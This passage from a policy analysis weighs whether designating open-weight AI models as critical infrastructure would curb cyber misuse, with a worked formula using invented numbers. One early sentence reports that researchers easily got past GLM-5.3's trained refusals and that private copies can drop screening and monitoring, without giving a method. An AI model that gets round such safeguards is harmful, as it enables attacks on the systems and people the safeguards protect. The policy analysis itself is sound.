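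Some developers already test their models without designation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone running a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, and the researchers at Anthropic had little trouble getting past the trained refusals that remained.

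Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. It might have been more dangerous without the change, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Reducing a model's abilities is still more promising than adding refusals, because a model that never learned a skill is harder to misuse than one trained to refuse requests for it.

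A binding rule could do more than these voluntary steps if it let officials delay a release until the developer had fixed a serious problem. But designation in the United States doesn't give officials that power, and the federal review of advanced models currently excludes open weights.

#### Protecting development

Security standards would do little to reduce misuse of an open-weight model, because preventing theft before release would only keep a thief from getting the weights a few weeks early.

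Security standards would matter more for closed models. If criminals stole the weights of a leading closed model, they could run it privately without safeguards several months before an open-weight model of similar ability appeared. A designated AI sector would include closed developers, so its security standards could reduce misuse by preventing such thefts. That benefit would not depend on any duty for open-weight developers. Its size is uncertain because the power grid's record doesn't show how many attacks such standards stop.

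#### Warning defenders

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. If a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw, companies have perhaps half a year to fix their systems before criminals can find such flaws in private with an open-weight model.

That is enough time to send a warning but not to write a regulation, since CIRCIA and the grid's standards have both progressed slowly. The grid's existing patching rule is also too slow, because GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to turn a published Firefox fix into an attack.

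Early warning has worked in some cases. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that the model had used, and Mozilla fixed it in the next major version. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Neither effort needed designation. The hospitals and utilities that most need warnings already belong to designated sectors, so designating AI would mainly add organisations that can supply warnings, such as developers and hubs. The experience of county election offices suggests that many small recipients would still lack the staff to act on warnings.

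#### Paying for security work

Designation doesn't guarantee money, as the cuts to CISA's election services showed, and Germany paid open-source maintainers without designating their projects.

Some useful defensive work is quite cheap. Firefox now receives weekly updates, so repeating the GLM-5.3 attack against every release for a year would cost about $52,000, at $1,000 a time. A public fund could pay for this and report any vulnerabilities it found to Mozilla before each update went out. Set-up would cost around $100,000, making it the larger expense in at least the first year.

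### How designation could increase misuse

#### Official support

Britain presented its designation of data centres partly as reassurance for investors, and designating a model might similarly persuade more organisations to adopt it. Subsidised computing or free hosting would probably increase adoption more. With wider adoption, more copies would circulate, more people would know how to adapt the model, and criminals would find better tools and instructions for it.

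Designation might raise misuse by attracting more users, but the size of this effect is very uncertain. None of the earlier cases measured whether designation changed how much people used a system, and designating polling places as critical infrastructure didn't increase the number of voters. Most new users would be legitimate, such as hospitals that adopt a model because officials support it, so misuse would probably grow more slowly than use. The risk would be greatest if the government supported a model with dangerous abilities that people would otherwise have overlooked.

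#### A duty to keep the model available

A duty to keep services running might make a hub hesitate to remove a dangerous model, just as designation could make it harder for the European Commission to recall a model that a utility depended on. The owner of CyberStrikeAI could withdraw the tool at once because nobody had a legal right to keep receiving it.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires security updates to stay available for at least ten years, which is a partial precedent for a duty to keep model weights available. The rule makes sense for repairs, but applied to weights it would keep an old version with a serious flaw or dangerous ability available long after a safer one had replaced it. A narrower duty would avoid this by requiring the hub to remove such a version from public download but keep a copy for investigators and existing critical users.

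#### Releases moving abroad

Strict duties might lead developers to publish from countries without them, or to stop publishing while others continue. The industry letter warns of this, but much of the shift has already happened, since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

If a costly US testing rule led the 300-person developer in the example release to give up open-weight models, criminals who preferred its model could use GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, possibly with better results. Legitimate users might switch too, and officials would lose a developer that responded to them.

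Designation could also lower misuse if Chinese and American developers had similar duties, because nobody could then escape them by moving between the two countries. Beijing's proposed export controls and the voluntary steps by Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that Chinese authorities and companies share some of the concern.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how these effects might combine. Let c be the share of all misuse that involves models covered by the new duties, and r the proportion of that misuse which the duties prevent. Some criminals will switch to other models, so let s be the fraction of the prevented misuse that reappears elsewhere. Finally, let g be the growth in use, and therefore in misuse, that official support brings. Total misuse then changes by

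c[(1 − r(1 − s))(1 + g) − 1].

Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year and 400 involve covered models (c = 0.4). The duties prevent a tenth of the 400, or 40 incidents (r = 0.1), but half of the criminals who would have caused them switch to another model (s = 0.5). The net reduction is 20 incidents, or 2% of the total. If support also increases use by 15% (g = 0.15), the remaining 380 incidents grow to 437. Adding the 600 that never involved covered models gives 1,037, a 3.7% increase in misuse.

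The formula slightly overstates the rise because it also applies the growth to the 20 incidents that moved to other models. If only the covered models became more popular, the total would be 1,034. The table uses the simpler formula, with c = 0.4 throughout.

| Misuse that the duties prevent (r) | Share that moves to other models (s) | Growth from official support (g) | Change in total misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
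| 10% | 50% | 0% | −2.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 15% | +3.7% |
| 10% | 0% | 15% | +1.4% |
| 10% | 100% | 15% | +6.0% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | −0.9% |

Under the first set of assumptions, support would cancel the benefit once it increased use by a little over 5%. This break-even point rises to nearly 18% if the duties prevent 30% of misuse and half of that misuse moves elsewhere. It doesn't depend on c, which affects only the size of the change.

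The real values are unknown, but the evidence suggests where they might lie. The share that moves is probably high if the duties cover only American developers, because criminals can download comparable or better Chinese models. The share that the duties prevent is probably low if they consist of reporting and server security, and could be higher if officials could hold back a dangerous model. Misuse is likely to grow much less than use. If use rose by 15% and misuse by 1.5%, the first set of assumptions would give a net fall in misuse of 1.4%.

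The formula also counts every incident equally, but an attack that shuts down a hospital does far more harm than a fraudulent email. Duties that prevented only a few incidents would still be worthwhile if they were the most harmful ones.

The calculation also omits help for defenders, which could matter more than the other terms because it works whichever model the attacker uses. If better warnings and faster patching prevented 5% of all incidents, the total in the second row would fall from 1,037 to about 985, 1.5% below the starting point. The government could provide that help to hospitals and utilities without designating any models.
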